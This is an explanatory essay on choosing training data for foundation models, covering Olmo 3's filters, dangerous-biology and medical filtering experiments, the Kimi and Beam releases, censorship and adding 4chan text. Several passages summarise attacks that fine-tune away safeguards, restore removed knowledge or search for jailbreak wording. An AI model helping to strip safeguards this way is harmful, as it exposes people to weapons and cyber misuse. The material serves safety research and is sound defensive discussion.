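# Choosing training data for foundation models when their later uses are unknown

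## Why the same text can be right for one use and wrong for another

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its makers train once, on a very large and varied collection of text, and that many people then adapt to different jobs. The same model may be used in both a customer-service chatbot and a tool for summarising contracts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the report that introduced the term, calls such models "unfinished intermediate objects" and notes that a different organisation may adapt them for purposes nobody foresaw. The makers therefore have to choose the training text before they know everything the model will be used for.

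Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) write in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* that text on tax law and monetary policy could help a model that advises people on retirement, but perhaps doesn't belong in one that makes up children's stories. Language that is acceptable in one year may also offend or sound dated in another, so they want someone to keep monitoring and re-evaluating the data. They make both points while proposing that training text be curated much as volunteers curate Wikipedia, but a company with paid curators would face the same problems.

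### How a foundation model is made

Olmo 3, a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about how it was made. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They reduced this number with filters, which are rules or classifiers that pick out documents for removal. Many filters score each document and remove those on the wrong side of a threshold. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites, about 1% of the pool. The team removed about 40% of the documents for being too short or too long, and another 22% for having too many symbols or too few letters. After they also removed repetitive pages and pages in languages other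 than English, 38.8 billion documents remained. Deleting duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. Curators commonly apply safety and ethical constraints at this stage too, also with simple rules, according to the overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

A quality filter favours text that resembles a chosen set of good examples, so choosing the examples involves guessing how the model will be used. For Olmo 3, the examples were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions. That choice makes sense for a model that will become an assistant, but less obviously for one that will write novels. The Olmo 3 team sorted the documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, into twenty grades of quality. They threw away the bottom 40% of every topic and repeated the best text up to seven times.

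A model learns from a body of text called its corpus, and the proportions of the corpus that come from different sources are called the data mixture. To set the mixture, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different proportions, measured how each did on a set of tests, and solved for the proportions with the best predicted average. The resulting corpus contained 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. It also included some mathematics and a very small amount of encyclopaedia text.

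In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the text of the corpus one token at a time. This produces a base model, which mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct solutions. The Olmo team made two versions from one base model, one that reasons at length before it answers and another that replies directly. Other people can adapt either version further, and any task or product at the end of that chain is a downstream use.

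The order matters because the stages differ greatly in price. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on rented computers for the first round of web filtering. Training the largest model took about 56 days, 47 of them for pretraining, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, at a cost they estimate at $2.75 million. A curator who regrets a filter can rerun it cheaply, but the model will not change until somebody repeats the pretraining and the post-training and product work built on the old base model.

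One experiment suggests that post-training struggles to supply knowledge that the original training data left out. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 5 billion parameters only on web text suited to American elementary schools, and a second model of the same design on unfiltered text. The restricted model explained gravity fairly well but defined Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". Restricted models of all three sizes the team tried scored at the bottom of the scale on eighth-grade mathematics. Post-training on questions that included more advanced material helped no more than post-training on elementary-school questions. Li and colleagues claim this only for the amounts of post-training they tested, so more might work better. The result also covers only missing knowledge, and much of the disagreement about training data is about whether later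 training can suppress something unwanted that a model did learn.

### What the word "appropriate" runs together

A curator who calls a text inappropriate may mean that it is useless for the task, that it will make the model's output harmful, or that people who read the output will object. A text can have any one of these problems without the others. Tax law is useless for training a story-writing model, but it harms and offends no one. A medical article from the 1950s can be courteous and still lead a model to recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. A swear word does little damage in a comedy sketch, but the same word in a kindergarten teaching app would draw angry complaints.

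Even a text's usefulness depends on who uses it. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a web corpus they built at the Chinese company Meituan. One step removes pages that share a template and differ only in a few values, such as tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions. Removing this sort of redundancy improved their models' test scores, so the step makes sense for a general model, but a retirement adviser would need the values that differ.

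Harmful text can also be high in quality. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a text rude, insulting or threatening. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored the documents in two widely used corpora and found that books were the most toxic source but also contained high-quality text. Documents with high toxicity had better text quality than those with low toxicity. One explanation is that novelists use criminals' vocabulary to make criminal characters convincing.

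It therefore seems best to define appropriateness as a relation between a text, a use, an audience and a date, and to specify all four when judging a text. The Olmo team faced a similar problem when they screened academic PDFs for personal information. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, so the team could not use those details to decide which documents to remove. Ettinger and colleagues instead considered whether people intend that type of document to be public, and decided to keep documents like the paper and remove documents like the statement.

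Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that human standards of appropriateness depend on context and change over time. An AI system built to a single universal standard would, they argue, have to serve too many audiences and would end up pleasing none. Their argument is about how AI systems behave, so it doesn't automatically apply to training text. They imagine a phone with one app for technical support and another for comedy writing, both using the same language model. The comedy app may use words that the support app may not. For both apps to work, the shared training data has to include jokes that would be wrong in technical support, and something after pretraining has to keep those jokes out of the support app's replies.

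### Four texts and four uses

The table shows how a curator who knew the model's later use might judge four texts. These judgments are illustrative, and a reader could fairly dispute several of them.

| Use | Tax statute | Crime novel with slurs | Medical article from the 1950s | Abusive forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement adviser | Keep: the substance of the job | Delete: no use, some risk of crude replies | Delete: outdated health advice | Delete: risk of insulting customers |
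| Children's stories | Delete: no use, though harmless | Delete: parents would object | Delete: no use, and dangerous if repeated | Delete: harmful and offensive |
| Content moderation | Delete: little use | Keep: slurs in a setting that is not abuse | Delete: little use | Keep: the very thing to detect |
| Historical research | Keep: evidence of the law of its day | Keep: evidence of speech and attitudes | Keep: evidence of what doctors believed | Keep: evidence of life online |

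The verdict varies within every column. If a curator has to mark each text simply "keep" or "delete", each of the four decisions will therefore be wrong for at least one use.

The content-moderation row reflects an observation by Longpre and colleagues that some applications require a model that does not produce toxic text, while the large communication platforms need models that recognise it. An example for historical research is the series of models that Kocur (2026) trained in *Wieszcz-XIX* on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Kocur released them with a warning that they reproduce the prejudice of the period, including antisemitic statements. A toxicity filter might have spared users that prejudice, but it would also have given historians a false picture of what Poles were printing.

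Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Language Model from 1913* that such a restricted model is useful to a historian because a modern model was trained on text that reveals how events turned out, so any foresight it shows about them may be memory. They trained theirs on English text from 1700 to 1913 and tried to remove every later trace, including library ownership stamps and web addresses in the scanned books. For that purpose, both a current medical textbook and the article from the 1950s are contaminants. The "keep" in the table applies to a historian studying the 1950s but not to one studying 1913, which is why the definition needs a date.

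Even in the children's row, where almost everything is deleted, strict filtering can remove suitable text. The filters meant to keep advanced material out of *LittleLearner* were so strict that they also rejected about 65% of the genuine elementary-school passages in a test set. Deleting text marked "no use" may also lose more than the table suggests, because a model can learn grammar, plot and reasoning from text whose subject is irrelevant to its eventual job. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to be generous in including sources that look remote from the task.

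### When the guess about uses changes

In practice the curator has to guess how the model will be used. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for the abusive forum posts. The second column shows how much keeping the posts, rather than deleting them, changes the value of each kind of product. The last two columns give two competing guesses about the chance that a product built on the model will be of each kind.

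| Use | Value of keeping the posts | Guess A | Guess B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement adviser | −1 | 50% | 50% |
| Children's stories | −6 | 30% | 15% |
| Content moderation | +10 | 10% | 25% |
| Historical research | +3 | 10% | 10% |
| **Expected value of keeping** | | **−1.0** | **+1.4** |

The expected value is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. Under guess A, it is (0.5 × −1) + (0.3 × −6) + (0.1 × 10) + (0.1 × 3) = −1.0, so the curator should delete the posts. Under guess B, it is +1.4, so the curator should keep them. Each percentage point that moves from children's stories to content moderation adds 0.16, so a shift of just over six points, rather than the full 15, is enough to change the answer. Probably no one can forecast the uses of an unfinished model that closely.

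The values can also change. Under guess B, if a regulator starts a few years later to fine firms whose chatbots insult customers, the adviser's loss might grow from 1 to 4. The total would then fall to −0.1, and deletion would again be the better choice. Under guess A, if post-training can keep most of the abuse out of the children's stories, the loss there might fall from 6 to 2. The total would then rise to +0.2, and the posts should stay. A curator who could build a separate corpus for every use would keep the posts only for moderation and history. Under guess A that is worth (0.1 × 10) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3, against zero for deleting them everywhere, so 1.3 is the most value the curator should give up to separate the corpora. The calculation also assumes a complete list of uses, so it leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

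Ettinger and colleagues measured a milder conflict of this kind. They worked out the best mixture for question answering, mathematics and code separately, and trained small models on each. Each specialised mixture did best on its own subject. The compromise they adopted for Olmo 3 did slightly worse than the specialised mixture on each subject but clearly better than the natural proportions of the source text. On code, where the score measures error and lower is better, the specialised mixture reached 0.481, the compromise 0.489 and the natural proportions 0.592. The compromise loses little performance here, probably because all three uses benefit from much the same text. The forum posts are a harder case because the same text can help the moderator and harm the storyteller.

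*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) does not recommend any one way of filtering, because the range of possible filters and downstream uses is so vast. It refers developers to suggestions that depend on the application and the communities they mean to serve. This is good advice for developers who know the application, but those who don't still have to guess.

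There are four competing views on what to do when the developer does not know how a model will be used. The first is to remove unsuitable text before training. The second is to keep almost everything and correct the model later. The third is to choose text for a specific purpose or community. The fourth is to keep all the text but label or rewrite the troubling parts so that the model learns them in context. The views differ on whether one filter can serve many uses, how quickly text, models and judgements about what is offensive go out of date, and how much anyone can still review after a dataset is released.

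## The case for removing unsuitable text before training

People who want developers to filter early begin with material that is unsuitable for nearly every use. Instructions for making a biological weapon, for example, do not belong in a retirement adviser, a children's storyteller or a content-moderation tool, so a developer can delete them from a corpus without knowing which of these products somebody will build. Some material is also illegal to possess for any purpose, as sexual images of children are in many countries.

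Supporters of removal also point out that removing too much text is easier to repair than removing too little. A developer who removes too much can train the model further on the missing text. But if the developer removes too little and then publishes the model's weights (its parameters), everyone who downloads them has a permanent copy. The argument is strongest for such open-weight models, because a company that runs a model only on its own computers can still withdraw it or screen its answers.

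On this view, not knowing the later uses is a reason for caution. Let p be the chance that a legitimate use for the text turns up, and c the cost of doing without the text and then supplying it. Let q be the chance that somebody misuses a model that kept the text, and H the harm that follows. Removal has the lower expected cost when p × c is less than q × H. To take invented numbers, a 50% chance of needing the text and a cost of $200,000 give an expected cost of $100,000. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a billion-dollar harm has the same expected cost, so the developer would be indifferent. Removal is favoured if the text could help somebody build a weapon that killed thousands of people, because the harm would be far greater than a billion dollars. The same reasoning favours keeping a rude joke, because the harm it could do is tiny.

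### Why later training may only hide knowledge

A developer could instead leave the text in and teach the model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training. The trouble is that the knowledge stays in the parameters. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath. Anyone who has the weights can train the wrapper away. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo the safeguards of the time within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.)

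Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to erase a capability from a finished model. This would suit a developer who discovers a danger only after training. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that none of the methods tested could erase a capability, withstand attempts to restore it and also spare related useful skills. The experiments used harmless capabilities, such as recalling facts and running code, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and someone may yet find a better method. For now, a developer can't count on being able to repair an open-weight model after training.

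### How a filter finds the text

The simplest filter is a blocklist of terms or web addresses. O'Brien and colleagues made theirs by giving a language model 24,453 biology documents with some bearing on weapons and having it pick out the key terms. A program then searched the whole corpus for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to raise concern and passed without further checks.

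Searching for keywords takes little computation, but it ignores context. A food-hygiene leaflet can mention pathogens without containing any dangerous knowledge. A classifier uses the whole document to estimate the probability that it contains the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The developer then sets the probability above which documents are removed. A lower threshold removes more of the dangerous documents but also more of the harmless ones.

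A staged filter applies the blocklist first and runs the classifier only on the documents it flags. The classifier then processes far fewer documents, and here it used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the final part of the corpus, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents, but the two stages together removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the blocklist flagged. A developer who worries more about missing unsuitable text than about losing good text can skip the classifier and delete everything the blocklist flags.

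### A test on dangerous biology

To find out whether filtering works, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying whether and how strictly they filtered the text. They then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts and laboratory techniques closely related to dangerous ones, rather than testing knowledge of weapons directly.

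Always picking the longest of the four answers to a question scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. So the team first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and subjects other than biology.

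They then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models that had only post-training safeguards.

A milder test may matter more when nobody knows the later uses. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents with no bad intentions. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models remained just as ignorant of the dangerous biology. Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that uses post-training to scramble how a model processes harmful material, soon stopped working. Filtering can therefore protect against accidents in products the developer doesn't know about.

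Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The team wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered and unfiltered models all did well on these questions. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages, so the two methods work better together, but no combination held up when a model was both trained further and given passages. The team also tried adding false biology to the corpus to mislead the model. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions, perhaps because it taught them to recognise the kind of answer that scores well.

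O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run it could probably run it for longer. The researchers think obtaining suitable text may be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset of harmless substitutes and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. A cleverer attack might have succeeded. Their models were also weaker than other open models of similar size and had not been trained as chatbots.

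Such a filter has two further limits for developers. The team used an existing set of questions to define dangerous knowledge, so they didn't have to decide where legitimate virology ends. They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, because filtering out toxic text has sometimes left models easier to provoke. The result therefore supports removing a narrow body of technical knowledge but offers little support for cleaning up a corpus more broadly.

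### Removing words instead of documents

A long and useful document may contain only a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens and keeping the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a closely related field. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability but could learn some medicine.

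About 77% of the documents in the corpus contained medical words. A classifier that judged whole documents marked 18% of the corpus's documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Deleting them therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical passages in the rest.

Removing a token means changing what the model learns from it. Pretraining works by reducing the model's total prediction error:

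error = sum of m × (−log probability of the correct token)

Normally m is 1 for every token, but Rathi and Radford set it to 0 for medical tokens. The model can still read a drug's name when predicting the words that follow, but training no longer pushes it to predict the name. In a stricter version, they also replaced each medical token with a blank placeholder so that the model never saw it.

They measured the effect as a compute penalty, which is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error on medical text. The penalty grew with the size of the model. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was more than 7,000 for the stricter version, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. At a penalty of 7,000, a filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained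 with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations. Removing tokens slightly reduced their scores in biology but not in other subjects.

This doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much effort. Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered models on medical articles until they caught up with the unfiltered one. The largest model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. When whole documents were removed instead, it needed only 1.5 times as much. That is a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering, perhaps because medicine appears all over the web and specialised virology does not. A developer who wants to remove a common subject probably has to filter individual tokens.

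A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can also give users useless answers about it. When asked how adults catch botulism, one of the filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A refusal would have been better, and Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model could still be trained to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents had trouble telling the two kinds of question apart.

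The method also depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold made up for poor labels in large enough models, but those models then performed somewhat worse on everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

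### When a legitimate use appears later

Suppose a developer removes advanced virology from the training data, and a vaccine laboratory later wants to use the model. Rathi and Radford argue that the developer could train the model on the missing material at reasonable cost without starting again, while an attacker would still find this expensive. If they are right, c in the calculation above is fairly small, and removal is a better choice than it first appears.

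They found that a filter started after 40% of training was roughly ten times less effective than one that ran from the start. They conclude that most of the benefit comes early, so a developer could add the sensitive text near the end. But the experiment tested models that saw the text first and lost it later, which is the reverse of adding it near the end. Their attack experiment is closer to this case. The filtered models caught up after enough medical text, and larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to do so.

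If a developer can easily restore filtered knowledge, an attacker may be able to do so without much difficulty. The main difference is that the developer still has the text the filter removed, while the attacker has to find it or pay experts to write it. Restoring the knowledge probably requires actual text, not just practice questions. For example, the model that Li and colleagues trained on elementary-school text gained nothing extra from post-training on more advanced questions.

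A company that keeps its weights private can take a simpler approach, offering the public a filtered model and vetted customers an unfiltered one, as Rathi and Radford suggest. O'Brien and colleagues mention another possibility. Because filtered models can work from passages supplied to them, the company could connect one to a database of sensitive research and let only trusted users search it. It could then grant or revoke a laboratory's access without any further training. Neither arrangement works for open weights, because the developer can't control who uses them or what those users add.

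### What developers remove in practice

Rathi and Radford note that most leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do some basic filtering for safety. Few describe it in detail. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues listed several developers that mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

Developers also filter text for reasons that have little to do with weapons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicate text, which a model might memorise, along with sexual content and unnecessary personal data. It plans to filter for specific harms in future training. Beam seems to have learned plenty of sensitive biology. It correctly answered 52% of the questions in a practical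 virology test, compared with 21.1% for human experts, though the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

Reflection therefore relies on post-training to prevent misuse. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These are good results for an open-weight model, but they apply only to the model as released, before anyone has tried to train the refusals away.

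*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The company had some reason not to rely on refusals, since NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the safeguards of the previous model, Kimi K3, had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations in American and British government tests.

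The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%. Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

One likely reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot removed the data late. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot took security-related data out of two later stages, a middle phase of training on more specialised text and the reinforcement learning that rewards successful work. The new model appears to share its base with Kimi K3, so it would have kept whatever the earlier pretraining taught it. Rathi and Radford's timing experiment suggests that removal this late would have only a modest effect. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, so it is harder to remove than specialised virology. Even filtering from the start might not have worked much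 better.

Both companies justified their releases partly by comparison with other models. Reflection judged that Beam does not materially add to the dangers of existing open-weight models like it. Maier reports that Moonshot said its model remains behind private models that have been available to the public for at least three months. This is less caution than the argument for removal requires. If every developer measures itself against its rivals, each can release a more dangerous model as soon as the others have.

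### The same tools in a censor's hands

A filter that removes virology from training data can just as easily remove history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make AI models safer are also building tools for censorship, because the methods work equally well for whoever chooses the target. They compare filtering before training with refusals and rules applied while a model is running. Filtering is the most expensive and difficult of the three but has the deepest effect.

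According to a newspaper investigation, Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of sensitive keywords. The Communist Party's official newspaper has built a corpus of approved text for training. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Western models have been more guarded on some subjects when users write in Simplified Chinese, because government censorship has shaped so much of the text available in it.

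This objection is uncomfortable because it implies that the main advantage of filtering is also a danger. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing it, the view that tricks for getting around a model's refusals are a safeguard for people living under repressive governments. But no trick will make a model reveal an event it never learned about. A user could supply a document about the event, but would have to find one first.

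Supporters of removal can reply that censors have easier methods than filtering training data. A government can ban a model outright, and a company can change its model's hidden instructions in minutes. Ending research on filters would hinder censors little, but it would deprive open-weight models of one of the few safeguards that withstand much tampering. Ball and Hackemann themselves don't want safety research to stop. They ask for openness about how companies shape their models, tests that reveal suppressed information without the company's help, and enough competing models that users can switch.

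However, publishing everything a weapons filter removed would help someone who wanted to build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the filtered text. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the filter's purpose and how much text it removes, and to let independent auditors inspect the deleted documents. Auditing works best when the filter's target is narrow. An auditor can check whether a deleted paper describes a dangerous laboratory technique, but would find it much harder to check deletions made under a rule like the Chinese ban on output "harming the nation's image".

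## The case for keeping almost everything and correcting the model later

The arguments for keeping and for removing text both start from the fact that nobody can list all the products people will build on a foundation model. Developers therefore can't know which text those products will need. Deleting abusive forum posts makes the children's storyteller safer, but may leave a content moderator with a model that barely recognises abuse. People who favour keeping text would train on a broad corpus and shape the model's behaviour in post-training, which costs far less to repeat than pretraining. They can still delete duplicates, spam and illegal material, but they distrust filters that judge text by its decency or quality.

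People who favor keeping almost everything can point to an experiment by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

### Language as people use it

In 2021 a paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues set off a heated dispute about the biases that language models learn from web text. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg replied that some uses need a model of how people actually use language, rather than how someone thinks they should. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, accepts this argument. For example, a researcher studying racism in online conversation needs data that still contains the racist comments.

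But Rogers adds the condition that the corpus must be a fair sample of whatever the researcher wants to study. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on articles that Reddit users had shared, so it is decent evidence about Reddit users but poor evidence about everyone else. An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper suggested that training sets had become so large that they were no longer samples but the entire universe of data. Rogers answers that much speech never reaches the open web, because some people lack access to it and because companies such as Facebook restrict access to what their users write. A developer who keeps everything in a web crawl has therefore still selected data, though not deliberately.

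Most developers also want a model that does a particular job, and a faithful sample may not suit that job. Most everyday questions are about things like the time and the weather, so a natural sample of them would be poor training for a system meant to answer hard ones.

Goldberg and another researcher, Jacob Buckman, also made the more practical suggestion that a developer could keep the hate speech, let the model form a clear internal representation of it, and then use that representation to catch hate speech as the model writes. Rogers thought this might work, but that only experiments could show whether it did. Somebody would still have to define the unwanted text and collect examples to test the result, so the approach doesn't avoid curation.

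### Adding abuse on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this suggestion in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Earlier research had found that post-training leaves a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text in place and only bypasses them. They reasoned that if these mechanisms survive anyway, it might help to make them distinct enough to find and suppress.

Their explanation depends on how a model stores concepts. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which one can picture as arrows in a space with many dimensions. Concepts tend to correspond to directions in this space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to lie close together. Li and colleagues call a concept entangled when its direction lies close to that of another concept:

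entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other concepts j

Each v is an arrow of length one. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the directions for "abusive" and "about religion" have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model ten units away from abuse then also pushes it eight units away from religion, so the model may start to avoid harmless remarks about churches. With an overlap of 0.1, the same push would move it one unit away from religion.

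To see what affects entanglement, the team trained a toy model to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions, so the average overlap could not go below 0.43. Patterns that the team made rare in the training text became more entangled than the rest. As the team restored examples of them, their overlap fell towards that of the common patterns, about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text may represent abuse in a way that overlaps with harmless concepts.

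The main experiment used Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that is older and much smaller than its relative Olmo 3. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestrained discussions. The team kept the clean text constant at about 20 billion tokens and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each step from different random starting points.

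The 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects (guessing would score 25%), accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan posts and 32.8% with 20% 4chan posts. The models also became better at distinguishing toxic statements from non-toxic ones. Simple classifiers that use the models' internal signals detected toxicity more accurately, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain was concentrated in a few components that became especially accurate, and a developer would use those components to control the model.

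Li and colleagues mainly used steering to control the models. Each time a model produces a token, steering shifts the signals in 30 of these components away from the toxic direction, without changing any parameters. They tried three strengths of steering, and also tried instructing the models to be respectful. They used 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences chosen to draw toxic text from an older model. A standard classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. The last two columns give the prediction error on ordinary web text, so a rise means the correction has damaged the model.

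| Correction | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Error: clean | Error: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
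| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was the more toxic of the two. Weak steering cut its ToxiGen score by two-thirds, from 49.50 to 16.25, but lowered the clean model's score only from 41.40 to 36.30. In the invented example of the forum posts, a similar reduction in the harm to children's stories, from 6 to 2, was enough to make the posts worth keeping.

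Strong steering makes the model worse at predicting the next token. At an error of 2.62, the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely ones. At 3.23, that number rises to 25, and the model's writing would probably be noticeably worse.

Comparing the two models row by row also favors the one trained on 4chan, because the same strength of steering raises its error more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model give similar errors (2.85 and 2.88), so comparing those settings is fairer. At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). With milder steering, it is less toxic on both tests. The benefit of training on 4chan looks real, but its size depends heavily on the test.

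Above 10%, the toxicity of the steered models began to rise again, although it stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues don't offer 10% as a general rule and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. With two more common kinds of post-training, the best share was nearer 15%. For models fine-tuned on worked examples, raising the share of 4chan posts from zero to 15% lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.27 to 37.45. For models trained on pairs of better and worse answers, it lowered the score from 38.86 to 26.88. The result for training on pairs is probably more useful to developers, since many already train their models this way.

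The team also ran an automated attack that searches for wording to make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the clean model complied with 46% of the 200 requests and the 4chan model with 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be luck. Without steering, both models complied at least 80% of the time.

There are good reasons not to base a policy on this experiment alone. The models learned from less than 0.5% as much text as Olmo 3. The experiment also added a known quantity of 4chan posts, which are concentrated abuse, to clean text. That isn't quite the same as leaving a toxicity filter off a web crawl, because the filter would also delete novels, slang and arguments about racism. Finally, steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off and use the unsteered model, which scored 49.50.

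### Whether large models need quality filters

Much of the text that filters delete is garbled, repetitive or dull rather than abusive. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether developers need to remove even this. They valued a corpus by the lowest prediction error that a model of any size could reach after training on it for any length of time. Most research on filters instead looks for the text that gives the best model for a fixed budget, which favours filtering because training on poor text uses up budget that could go to better text.

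The team took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it. The loosest required a few common English words and kept 50.4% of the text. The strictest combined several rules with a quality classifier and kept 2.1%. The team then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. They measured error on three collections of cleaner or more educational text, so the raw crawl had no obvious advantage.

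Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the raw crawl than on any of the five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of doing better with the raw crawl than with four of the five, even after 100 billion tokens of training. One explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to process bad text separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere. The filtered versions were also smaller, and a model gains little from another pass through text it has already seen dozens of times, while the raw crawl still contains new text. To check whether the strictest filter had done worse only because it left too little text, Mohri and colleagues supplied several times as much text from that filter, but the raw crawl still gave better results.

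They then deliberately made the crawl worse, adding documents of random letters in one version and real web pages with the words in random order in another. Large enough models tolerated the random letters fairly well. The shuffled pages helped, given enough training, even when they outnumbered the untouched ones. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large model can learn something from that.

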